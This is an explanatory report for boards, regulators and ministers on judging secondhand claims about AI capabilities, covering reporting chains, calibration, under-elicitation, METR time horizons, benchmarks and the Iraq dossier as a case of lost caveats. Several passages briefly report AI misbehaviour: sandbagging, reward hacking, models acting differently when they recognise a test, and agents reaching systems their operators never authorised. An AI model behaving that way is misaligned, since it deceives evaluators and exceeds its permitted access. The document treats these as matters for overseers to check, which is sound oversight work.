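# How boards, regulators and ministers should weigh secondhand reports of what AI models can do

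## Who tells overseers what AI models can do, and what calibration means

Company directors, regulators, legislators and government ministers make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them are not technical experts, and they seldom test an AI system themselves. In this report, "overseer" means anyone in this position. An overseer may have to decide whether a company should release a new system or whether a law needs changing, and relies largely on what other people report.

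A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as Claude or ChatGPT. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text and other data instead of programming each skill, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Knowledge about a model therefore starts with the few people who tested it, and everyone else gets it from them. A reporting chain is the series of people and documents that a finding passes through between the researcher and the overseer. An intermediary is anyone in the chain who passes on a finding they did not produce.

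### From the test to the overseer

Most such findings concern a capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it usually does in ordinary use. A model may be able to write working attack software but refuse nearly everyone who asks for it. Another may fail at a hard problem in a quick chat but solve it when given an hour and the right tools.

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show whether, or how well, a model can do a kind of task. It can be as simple as a set of exam questions, or it can be a study in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Developers describe a model's tests, results and safeguards in a document usually called a system card or model report.

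Suppose that a developer's test team gives a new model 20 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each. The team has the exercises, the list of tools the model could use and a full log of every attempt. It writes in an internal report that the model completed six exercises and none of the hardest four, with the caveat that the model might do better with better tools. A manager who has several such reports to condense tells the executives that hacking ability is limited and below the company's threshold for concern. A government institute may also have run its own tests and written its own summary. A briefer, perhaps a civil servant or a company officer, reduces all of this to two lines, telling the overseer that the new model is not a serious hacking risk.

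Nobody in the chain lied, and that sentence may well be true, but it gives a judgment about danger in place of a count of exercises and leaves out the remark about tools. How many people relay the finding, and whether the overseer ever gets the longer document, depend a good deal on who the overseer is.

### What reaches a company board

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Under the policy, the company's own specialists draft a Risk Report on what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much danger remains. Colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development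 and release go ahead. Afterward, they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is an independent body tasked with holding Anthropic to its mission. Its members own no shares in the company and need not be AI specialists. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust.

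Ordinarily, then, the directors and trustees receive the full report along with a decision the executives have already made. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. Outside review is compulsory only in a still narrower case, when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organization GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

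Risk Reports come out every three to six months, and each may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Outside reviewers, when there are any, get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a director may well read it before any outsider has responded. Anthropic has said it will try to get the review finished first, and may later require that. Between reports, the policy requires the company to brief the Trust regularly on evaluations and safeguards. Older papers may mention "Capability Reports", a term introduced in version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024. Risk Reports have replaced them and also cover the overall level of risk.

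Directors elsewhere may be told much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a policy it has since rewritten, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores cover only written commitments, so a company with a thin document may brief its board better or worse than the document suggests.

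### What the law sends to regulators

A regulator is outside the company and usually gets what the law, or a code attached to the law, requires the company to hand over. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has a Code of Practice, which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the act. Those who sign its safety chapter must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before they place a model on the market.

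The Model Report has to describe the model's capabilities and explain in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It also has to name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which are useful for non-experts to know but rarely appear in briefings. The developer must build in a safety margin for errors in its own assessment, such as under-elicitation, which means testing a model with too little effort, tooling or time to bring out what it can do. The margin must also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

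The code lets developers choose the form of their risk estimates. A developer may give a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or just write "moderate". Two companies can therefore comply fully and still give the AI Office estimates that it cannot easily compare.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, reviewed what outsiders could learn about the leading models. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended a policy of "trust but verify", but took no position on any particular bill. Three months later, in September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

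Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable models). Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role outside parties played. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that all this may appear in a system card, so a developer can meet its legal duty with the same document it writes for technical readers.

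Developers report other information privately. Under the act, as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that might arise from their internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they follow another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that state officials may share those incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. A state legislator can read every transparency report but sees an incident report only if an official chooses to share it.

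### What a minister hears

In Britain, the chain of reports can begin inside the government, where the AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute shares its findings with the companies, which use them to strengthen safeguards, with national security partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and with foreign counterparts. The findings also inform policy decisions. In December 2025 the institute also published its first public overview, based on two years of testing.

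Unlike many overseers, a British minister thus has a source of test results that does not depend on the developer's account. But the factsheet does not set out how a result should reach an individual minister, or any duty to send the minister the full version. A minister probably receives whatever officials and advisers think is worth the minister's time, whereas an Anthropic director receives the whole Risk Report under a written rule.

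A newer arrangement would put outsiders closer to the original test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent examiners who have much the same access as an employee. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and so has a stake in how well this appears to work. The idea also has support outside the company, since by Amodei's account the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. An embedded evaluator can see what a company left out of its report, but the overseer still hears about it secondhand.

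### Likelihood and calibration

A finding often comes with a probability attached, whichever route it takes. One of the central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they are probably not very good at acting unnoticed. "Unlikely" expresses a likelihood, which is how probable someone judges a statement to be. The first limitation the report lists is that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

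If an adviser puts the chance of something at 70% and it doesn't happen, the adviser may still have been right, because things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Testing an adviser's probabilities therefore means comparing many of them with what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person puts things at 70%, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

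In the invented record below, an adviser made ten forecasts about a new model and gave each of them a 70% chance.

| Forecast, each at 70% | Came true? |
|---|---|
| Completes half of a set of hacking exercises | Yes |
| Builds a working online shop unaided | Yes |
| Beats the previous model at mathematics | Yes |
| Finds a flaw that testers planted in some software | No |
| Translates a contract without serious error | Yes |
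| Runs a simulated business at a profit for a month | No |
| Matches a doctor's reading of 50 case notes | Yes |
| Finishes a day-long programming task | Yes |
| Reproduces the analysis in a published experiment | No |
| Applies a tax rule correctly in ten cases out of ten | Yes |

Seven of the ten predictions came true, so on this record the adviser is well calibrated, and the three misses do not count against that. The 70% figure would look too cautious if all ten had come true, and much too bold if only three had.

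Ten forecasts are a small sample, though. If each prediction really has a 70% chance of coming true and the outcomes are independent, the chance of exactly seven successes is only about 27%, and the chance of five or fewer is 15%. Luck matters less with a hundred such forecasts, where the number of successes would fall between 61 and 79 more than 90% of the time. An overseer who has heard three or four predictions from a briefer knows almost nothing about that briefer's calibration.

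A good adviser offers more than calibration. The adviser in the table gave all ten forecasts the same figure, which didn't help identify the three that would fail. Methods for scoring forecasts also take account of this.

### Wrong belief and wrong certainty

An overseer can be mistaken about a model in two ways. They can believe something false, for instance that a model cannot find flaws in banking software when it can. They can also believe something true with much more or much less confidence than the evidence warrants.

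The wrong degree of certainty is easy to miss because the belief itself looks right. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added, in its public log of changes to the policy, that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, although, in its view, the model had not reached the threshold that would have required such a case. A director who heard only "below the threshold" would have held the same belief as the company's experts but could not have explained why they were doing the extra work.

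A single good test can expose a false belief, but it usually takes a series of cases, like the one in the table, to reveal misplaced certainty, because almost any single outcome is compatible with a probability of 70% or 90%.

Reports can make a model seem weaker or stronger than it is. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Tests without these techniques tend to understate what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its internal Capability Report and judged the risk of a substantial understatement to be low.

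An overstatement can begin with an accurate sentence. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the two documents and concluded that both can be true. The prospectus relied on what Anthropic expects from future models, and Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A briefer who told a minister only that Anthropic's AI had reached the threshold would be crediting Mythos 5.2 with an ability that its developer says, with some uncertainty, that it lacks.

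## Trace the claim back to the test behind it

An overseer who hears that a model "reasons like a graduate student" or "can't help with a cyberattack" is hearing somebody's interpretation of a test, and should first find that test. The briefer should be able to name the document that first reported the result, the exact version of the model, the date, and what the testers counted as success. If the briefer can't, the claim may still be sensible, but the overseer should treat it only as an opinion.

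### Does the test support the claim?

With the original result in hand, an overseer can ask what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues propose this check in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in September 2025.

Tests can measure some things directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. When a claim is about an abstraction, such as intelligence or reasoning, somebody has to argue that the test score is good evidence of it. High accuracy at arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

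The guide's main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark, or standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65% right. Some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues considered three claims that someone might base on a high score.

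| Claim about the model | Does a high GPQA score support it? |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | For the most part |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences | Only with more evidence |
| It can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not |

The middle claim needs more evidence because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and because picking an answer from a list is different from composing one. To support the broadest claim, a developer would have to test several kinds of reasoning, compare the results with other established tests, and show that the ability carries over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles. The researchers describe these ratings as their own subjective judgments. Another expert might rate the middle claim more favorably, but would still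 have to explain how the missing fields and the answer format affect it.

The invented hacking briefing in the previous section fails this check. The risk from a model also depends on who can use it, how skilled they are and how well their targets are defended, and the 20 exercises measured none of these factors.

Salaudeen and colleagues worry mostly about companies that claim too much. The same three questions also expose claims that understate what a model can do. Those claims usually rest on a test the model failed.

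### Why a failure proves less than a success

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the model has to attack. In the spring of 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model had done it before. The three successes show that the model can complete the range under those conditions, even though it failed seven times.

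If all ten attempts had failed, the result would have been much harder to interpret. The model might have lacked the ability, or only the time, tools or clear instructions to use it. A success sets a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least that much. To establish an upper bound, a level the model cannot exceed, testers need good reason to think that nobody else could get more out of it.

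A reported success may not be genuine. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has people review suspicious runs for this before it publishes a result. Even a genuine success may not carry over to harder conditions. AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks that the model can already access when the test starts, so a success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended bank's network.

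Failed tests mislead mainly because of under-elicitation, which means the testers did not draw out all the model could do. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill. When it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72. Anthropic measured its Claude 3.6 Sonnet model at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. METR had previously measured the same model at 0.51 on the same part. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but an overseer who saw only the lower one would have thought the model much less capable.

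A test result also depends on the software around the model. A scaffold is a program that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared basic scaffolds with the best that outsiders had built. In late 2024, the better ones raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. The gap had since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether it would stay narrow.

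Testers also limit how much text a model can process on a task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These caps keep tests affordable and make models easier to compare. They used to do little harm, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added to the bill. AISI has since found evidence that standard caps may hide how much newer models can do in cybersecurity. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A test design that was adequate in 2024 may therefore understate what a 2026 model can do.

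An overseer can still learn something from a failed test, especially if a skilled team gave the model good tools, many attempts and a large budget. A later section explains how much. It is useful to ask the briefer what the testers did to help the model succeed.

### Saturated tests, suspicious models and unreleased versions

A test is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. In AISI's set of short hacking tasks, six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. A score like that is another lower bound. An overseer can't tell from it whether the model could also complete a task that would take an expert 20 hours or 200, and two models that both score 100% may differ widely in ability.

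A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from usual. It may, for example, sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, but it had no evidence of any model trying it spontaneously. Those findings cover models released up to October 2025, so they are weak reassurance about current ones.

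A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026 the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described incidents in which AI agents had reached external systems that their operators never meant them to touch. In some cases the agents had been told they were in a simulation, and they kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. An overseer can ask whether the testers looked for signs that the model recognized the test, and whether the results changed when they made the test more realistic.

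The version of the model tested also matters. AISI tested two versions of a model, both called Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. A result from an early version can therefore understate what the version customers eventually get can do. A statement about "the best AI" may also cover only models that the public can use. METR warns readers not to treat its public page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

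### What company reports leave out

An overseer who finds the right company document may still not learn how the company got from its test scores to its conclusion. Reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew serious criticism for this in June 2025. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and the remaining test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI did not explain why these results left o3 below its high-risk threshold, or what result would have put it above.

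The other two companies left similar gaps in their reports. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities relating to biological and similar weapons, but it gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 lacked dangerous hacking abilities. It reported that the model did generally better than an older one on three simulated networks, but it gave no figures, and the older model had already passed two of the three.

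Those conclusions may have been right. Answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon, so a model could outscore experts on a written test and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. But a company that relies on this argument can write it down and name the result that would change its mind. Both steps take little work, less than better elicitation or outside checks.

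Reports from 2026 partly address the complaint. Anthropic's August Risk Report sets out its central claims and lists the limits of its evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) points out that OpenAI has published data on how AI performs in the company's own research and that Google has begun to do the same. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing similar data.

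Outsiders still can't check much of the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine non-public information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. A legislator tracing the claim can't get past the redactions, but a director of the company could ask to see the rest.

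A published standard called STREAM, which a later section covers, sets out what developers should disclose about such tests.

### How to read a time horizon

Many claims about AI progress now cite a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. The length is the time a skilled human would need for the task. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR introduced the 50% version in March 2025.

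1. Researchers assemble a set of tasks. In early 2026 METR had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. Where they have no usable times, they estimate.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
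4. Researchers fit a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve that METR (2026) described in March has a simple formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half.

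Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on this method. Its 80% time horizon was only about one hour. A β of roughly 0.56 fits both figures, and the formula then gives these predictions:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A briefer could truthfully tell a minister that this model has a time horizon of either 12 hours or one hour. People usually quote the longer figure, which is the length of task at which the model fails half the time. An organization handing over its payroll would need a far higher success rate than either figure is based on. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve above to 99% would give about 12 seconds, but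 the curve is unreliable that far out.

A 50% success rate can include tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at how it did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, and a user may not know in advance which group a task belongs to.

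The name "time horizon" can also mislead. The measure reflects how hard a task is for people, and AI agents are typically several times faster than a person at the tasks they can do. A thousand one-hour sums don't count as a thousand-hour task. The human comparison is with a newly hired professional who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, unlike much office work.

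#### How precise the figures are

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the width of the interval to a nearly saturated test. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still concluded from it that a January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 was already much too low.

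Most of the problems come from long tasks. METR's early-2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). The choice of tasks also matters. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

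The trend in METR's time horizons is steadier than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced a bias by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

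METR's latest update, published on November 20, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It put the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original study's doubling time of about seven months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

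A minister who hears the new figures should take away that progress on such tasks is very fast. "AI can now do 27 hours of work by itself" is a bad summary because it omits the 50% success rate and the kind of task. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

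### Benchmark scores and real work

Two models can score about the same on benchmarks and perform very differently at a job. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then compared them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

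None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. An average of 65% reflects partial credit on tasks that a manager would still have sent back, so it can't mean that a model could take over 65% of the work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the important findings. But two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

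*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier report on the same project, gives several reasons why benchmarks differ from jobs. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

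A single index can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index by two points, it was well ahead in mathematics but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A board choosing a model to write software would have wanted the software engineering score.

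It is much less certain how far benchmarks overstate performance at work in general. Epoch is one research organization, and its tasks may not resemble those of a hospital or a tax office. Naam makes a far stronger claim, comparing time horizons inferred from scores on Epoch's index with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam converted the scores into time horizons rather than measuring the horizons directly, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Naam responds to both objections. The gap is in the same direction as the one Epoch found, though an overseer shouldn't repeat the multiples as if they were direct measurements.

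### A worked example: the minister's statement

On September 7, 2026, Narayan gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan wrote that the length of cyber tasks that the leading models "could reliably complete" had "doubled every five months since late 2024" and that the most recent models were well above that trend.

The statement credits testing that AISI published in May, in an article on how fast cyber capability is advancing. AISI had estimated in February that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months, using an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range shows how much any one model affects the estimate, but it doesn't cover other sources of error, such as the small number of long tasks or wrong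 estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| | AISI, May 2026 | The minister, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months, or 4.1 to 5.0 with one model left out | Five months |
| Success rate | 80% | "Reliably" |
| Tasks | Self-contained hacking exercises | "Cyber tasks" |
| Token limit | 2.5 million per task, which understates ability | Absent |
| Newest models | Well above the trend, possibly a new and faster one | "Substantially exceeding that trend" |
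| Level reached | For example, 16-minute tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Absent |

The paraphrase kept the right source, starting date and direction, and it included the newest models. Rounding 4.7 months to five makes little difference, since task lengths grow about 5.9-fold in a year if they double every 4.7 months and 5.3-fold if they double every five. Other research also supports the pace. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, at a 50% success rate.

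"Reliably" is the weakest word in Narayan's sentence. AISI does use the term "80% reliability", but a model that succeeds 80% of the time fails one task in five, which is more often than most listeners would probably expect from the word "reliably". That success rate may be more than enough for an attacker who can try again, but it may be too low for a company that wants an AI system to protect its network.

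The phrase "cyber tasks" is also broader than the evidence. AISI's exercises test skills such as finding weaknesses in software, and the institute cautions that they cover only some of what a real attack requires. The minister's statement could be understood to mean that models were reliably carrying out ever longer attacks on defended organizations, but AISI had not tested that.

Those two changes make the models sound more capable, but leaving out the token limit makes them sound less capable. AISI limited tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. An overseer can't assume that the overstatements and understatements cancel out, because they concern different things: how often the models succeed, what kind of task they face, and how many tokens the testers allow them.

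The sentence also gave Parliament the growth rate but not the current figure. Doubling every five months means something different if models are completing 16-minute tasks than if they are completing 16-hour ones. Sonnet 4.5's figure was 16 minutes, and by May the newest models were near the limit of what the test could measure.

The estimate was also seven months old when Narayan used it. If the trend had continued, the task length would have almost tripled since February, and AISI had already seen two models improve faster than that. A legislator deciding in September how quickly to strengthen hospital networks would have needed the institute's newest results, along with their success rate and token limit.

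## Compare each version of a report with the one before it

An overseer who has found the original result or assessment can compare it with every later version, as the previous section did with one sentence from a minister's statement. The method works on any claim that has been relayed several times. It requires the exact words of each version but no technical knowledge.

List the versions by date, with the name of whoever wrote each one. Copy the sentence about the point at issue from each version word for word, because a paraphrase would add another version. Then mark any change in probability, scope, conditions, source or date. The examples below are invented.

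| What to mark | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The model may be able to write attack software" | "The model can write attack software" |
| Scope | "Against small networks with no defenders" | "Against company networks" |
| Conditions | "When an expert guides it" | Absent |
| Source | "One team estimates" | "Experts agree" |
| Date | "In tests up to February" | "Now" |

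The overseer should look for additions as well as omissions. A change may be justified if the later writer had new evidence or cut a detail that made no difference to the decision. For each change, the overseer should ask the writer what they learned between the two versions. If they learned nothing, the overseer should rely on the earlier wording.

### The British dossier on Iraq

The best-documented example comes from the months before the Iraq War. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier arguing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The dossier drew on secret papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of Britain's intelligence agencies and other senior officials agree on assessments for ministers. Britain joined the US invasion in March 2003, and teams that searched Iraq afterward found no stockpiles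 of these weapons.

Two British inquiries later published much of the secret wording. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the first, which reported in July 2004. Sir John Chilcot chaired the second, which was much longer and reported in 2016.

| | JIC assessments, 2002 | Dossier, September 24, 2002 | Prime Minister Tony Blair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the intelligence | "Sporadic and patchy" (March), "limited" (September 9) | A general chapter on intelligence, without these warnings | "Beyond doubt" (foreword), "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (to Parliament) |
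| Ingredients for nerve agents | Size of the stocks uncertain | No explicit mention of the uncertainty | Absent |
| Chemical and biological production sites | No intelligence on their location | No explicit mention of the gap | Absent |
| Speed of use | Munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes | Some weapons "deployable within 45 minutes of an order" | Some weapons "ready within 45 minutes" |

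Most of the marks in this table concern how good the evidence was. The JIC believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Butler's committee found that the dossier's judgments went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them. The Chilcot report's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* reprints Butler's explanation of how the dossier could still mislead people. Experienced readers of JIC papers would have seen the warnings in them and allowed for them, but the public had only the dossier and could take its language to mean that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

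The claim about 45 minutes lost details or qualifications at almost every step. The original intelligence probably concerned short-range battlefield munitions, but the JIC's assessment of September 9 did not say so. The assessment kept the word "could" and a range of times, but the dossier had neither. The day after the dossier was published, *The Sun* ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom" over a story about British bases in Cyprus, far beyond the reach of a battlefield shell. Blair, who had included the claim in his own foreword to the dossier, told Parliament in February 2004 that he had not known, when MPs voted for war, that it referred only to battlefield weapons.

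Butler's committee concluded that the JIC should not have used the claim without stating what it was believed to refer to. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee added that the wording had raised suspicions that the claim was included for its "eye-catching character". Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, withdrew the underlying report later that year.

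#### What the inquiries and their critics concluded

Butler's committee found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence", as PBS NewsHour's *Britain's Iraq Intelligence Was Flawed, Inquiry Finds* (2004) reported, and no sign that ministers disbelieved what they told the public. But he called the missing warnings "a serious failing". Blair accepted the findings and admitted that the evidence had been "less certain, less well-founded" than his government had claimed. His political opponents, frustrated that Butler blamed no individual, called it the "no blame" report.

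Later judgments were harsher. In 2007 Butler told the House of Lords that neither Britain nor the United States had intelligence proving conclusively that Iraq had the weapons, and that Blair had been "disingenuous about that". Major General Michael Laurie, a former senior officer in defense intelligence, told the Chilcot inquiry that the dossier's purpose was to make a case for war. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director when the dossier came out, rejected Laurie's account.

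Chilcot concluded that the government had presented its judgments about the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier, but he faulted the JIC, a committee of intelligence chiefs, for not telling Blair that the intelligence did not establish the case "beyond doubt". The sentence in the foreword that used that phrase began with the words "What I believe". Chilcot pointed out that this made it a statement of Blair's belief, not of the JIC's judgment. Few readers would have noticed the difference.

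People still disagree about whether somebody removed the warnings from the dossier to win an argument or left them out in good faith. An overseer who compares versions can see that the warnings are missing without settling that question.

### The American estimate and its public version

American intelligence agencies also produced a secret version and a public one. The secret version, finished on October 1, 2002, was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the agencies. Three days later the CIA released a shorter, unclassified white paper, and Congress authorized the use of force the following week. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in a July 2004 report on the agencies' work.

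| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programs | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | "We have little specific information" | Absent |
| Nuclear program | The State Department's intelligence bureau sees no "compelling case" for a comprehensive one | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
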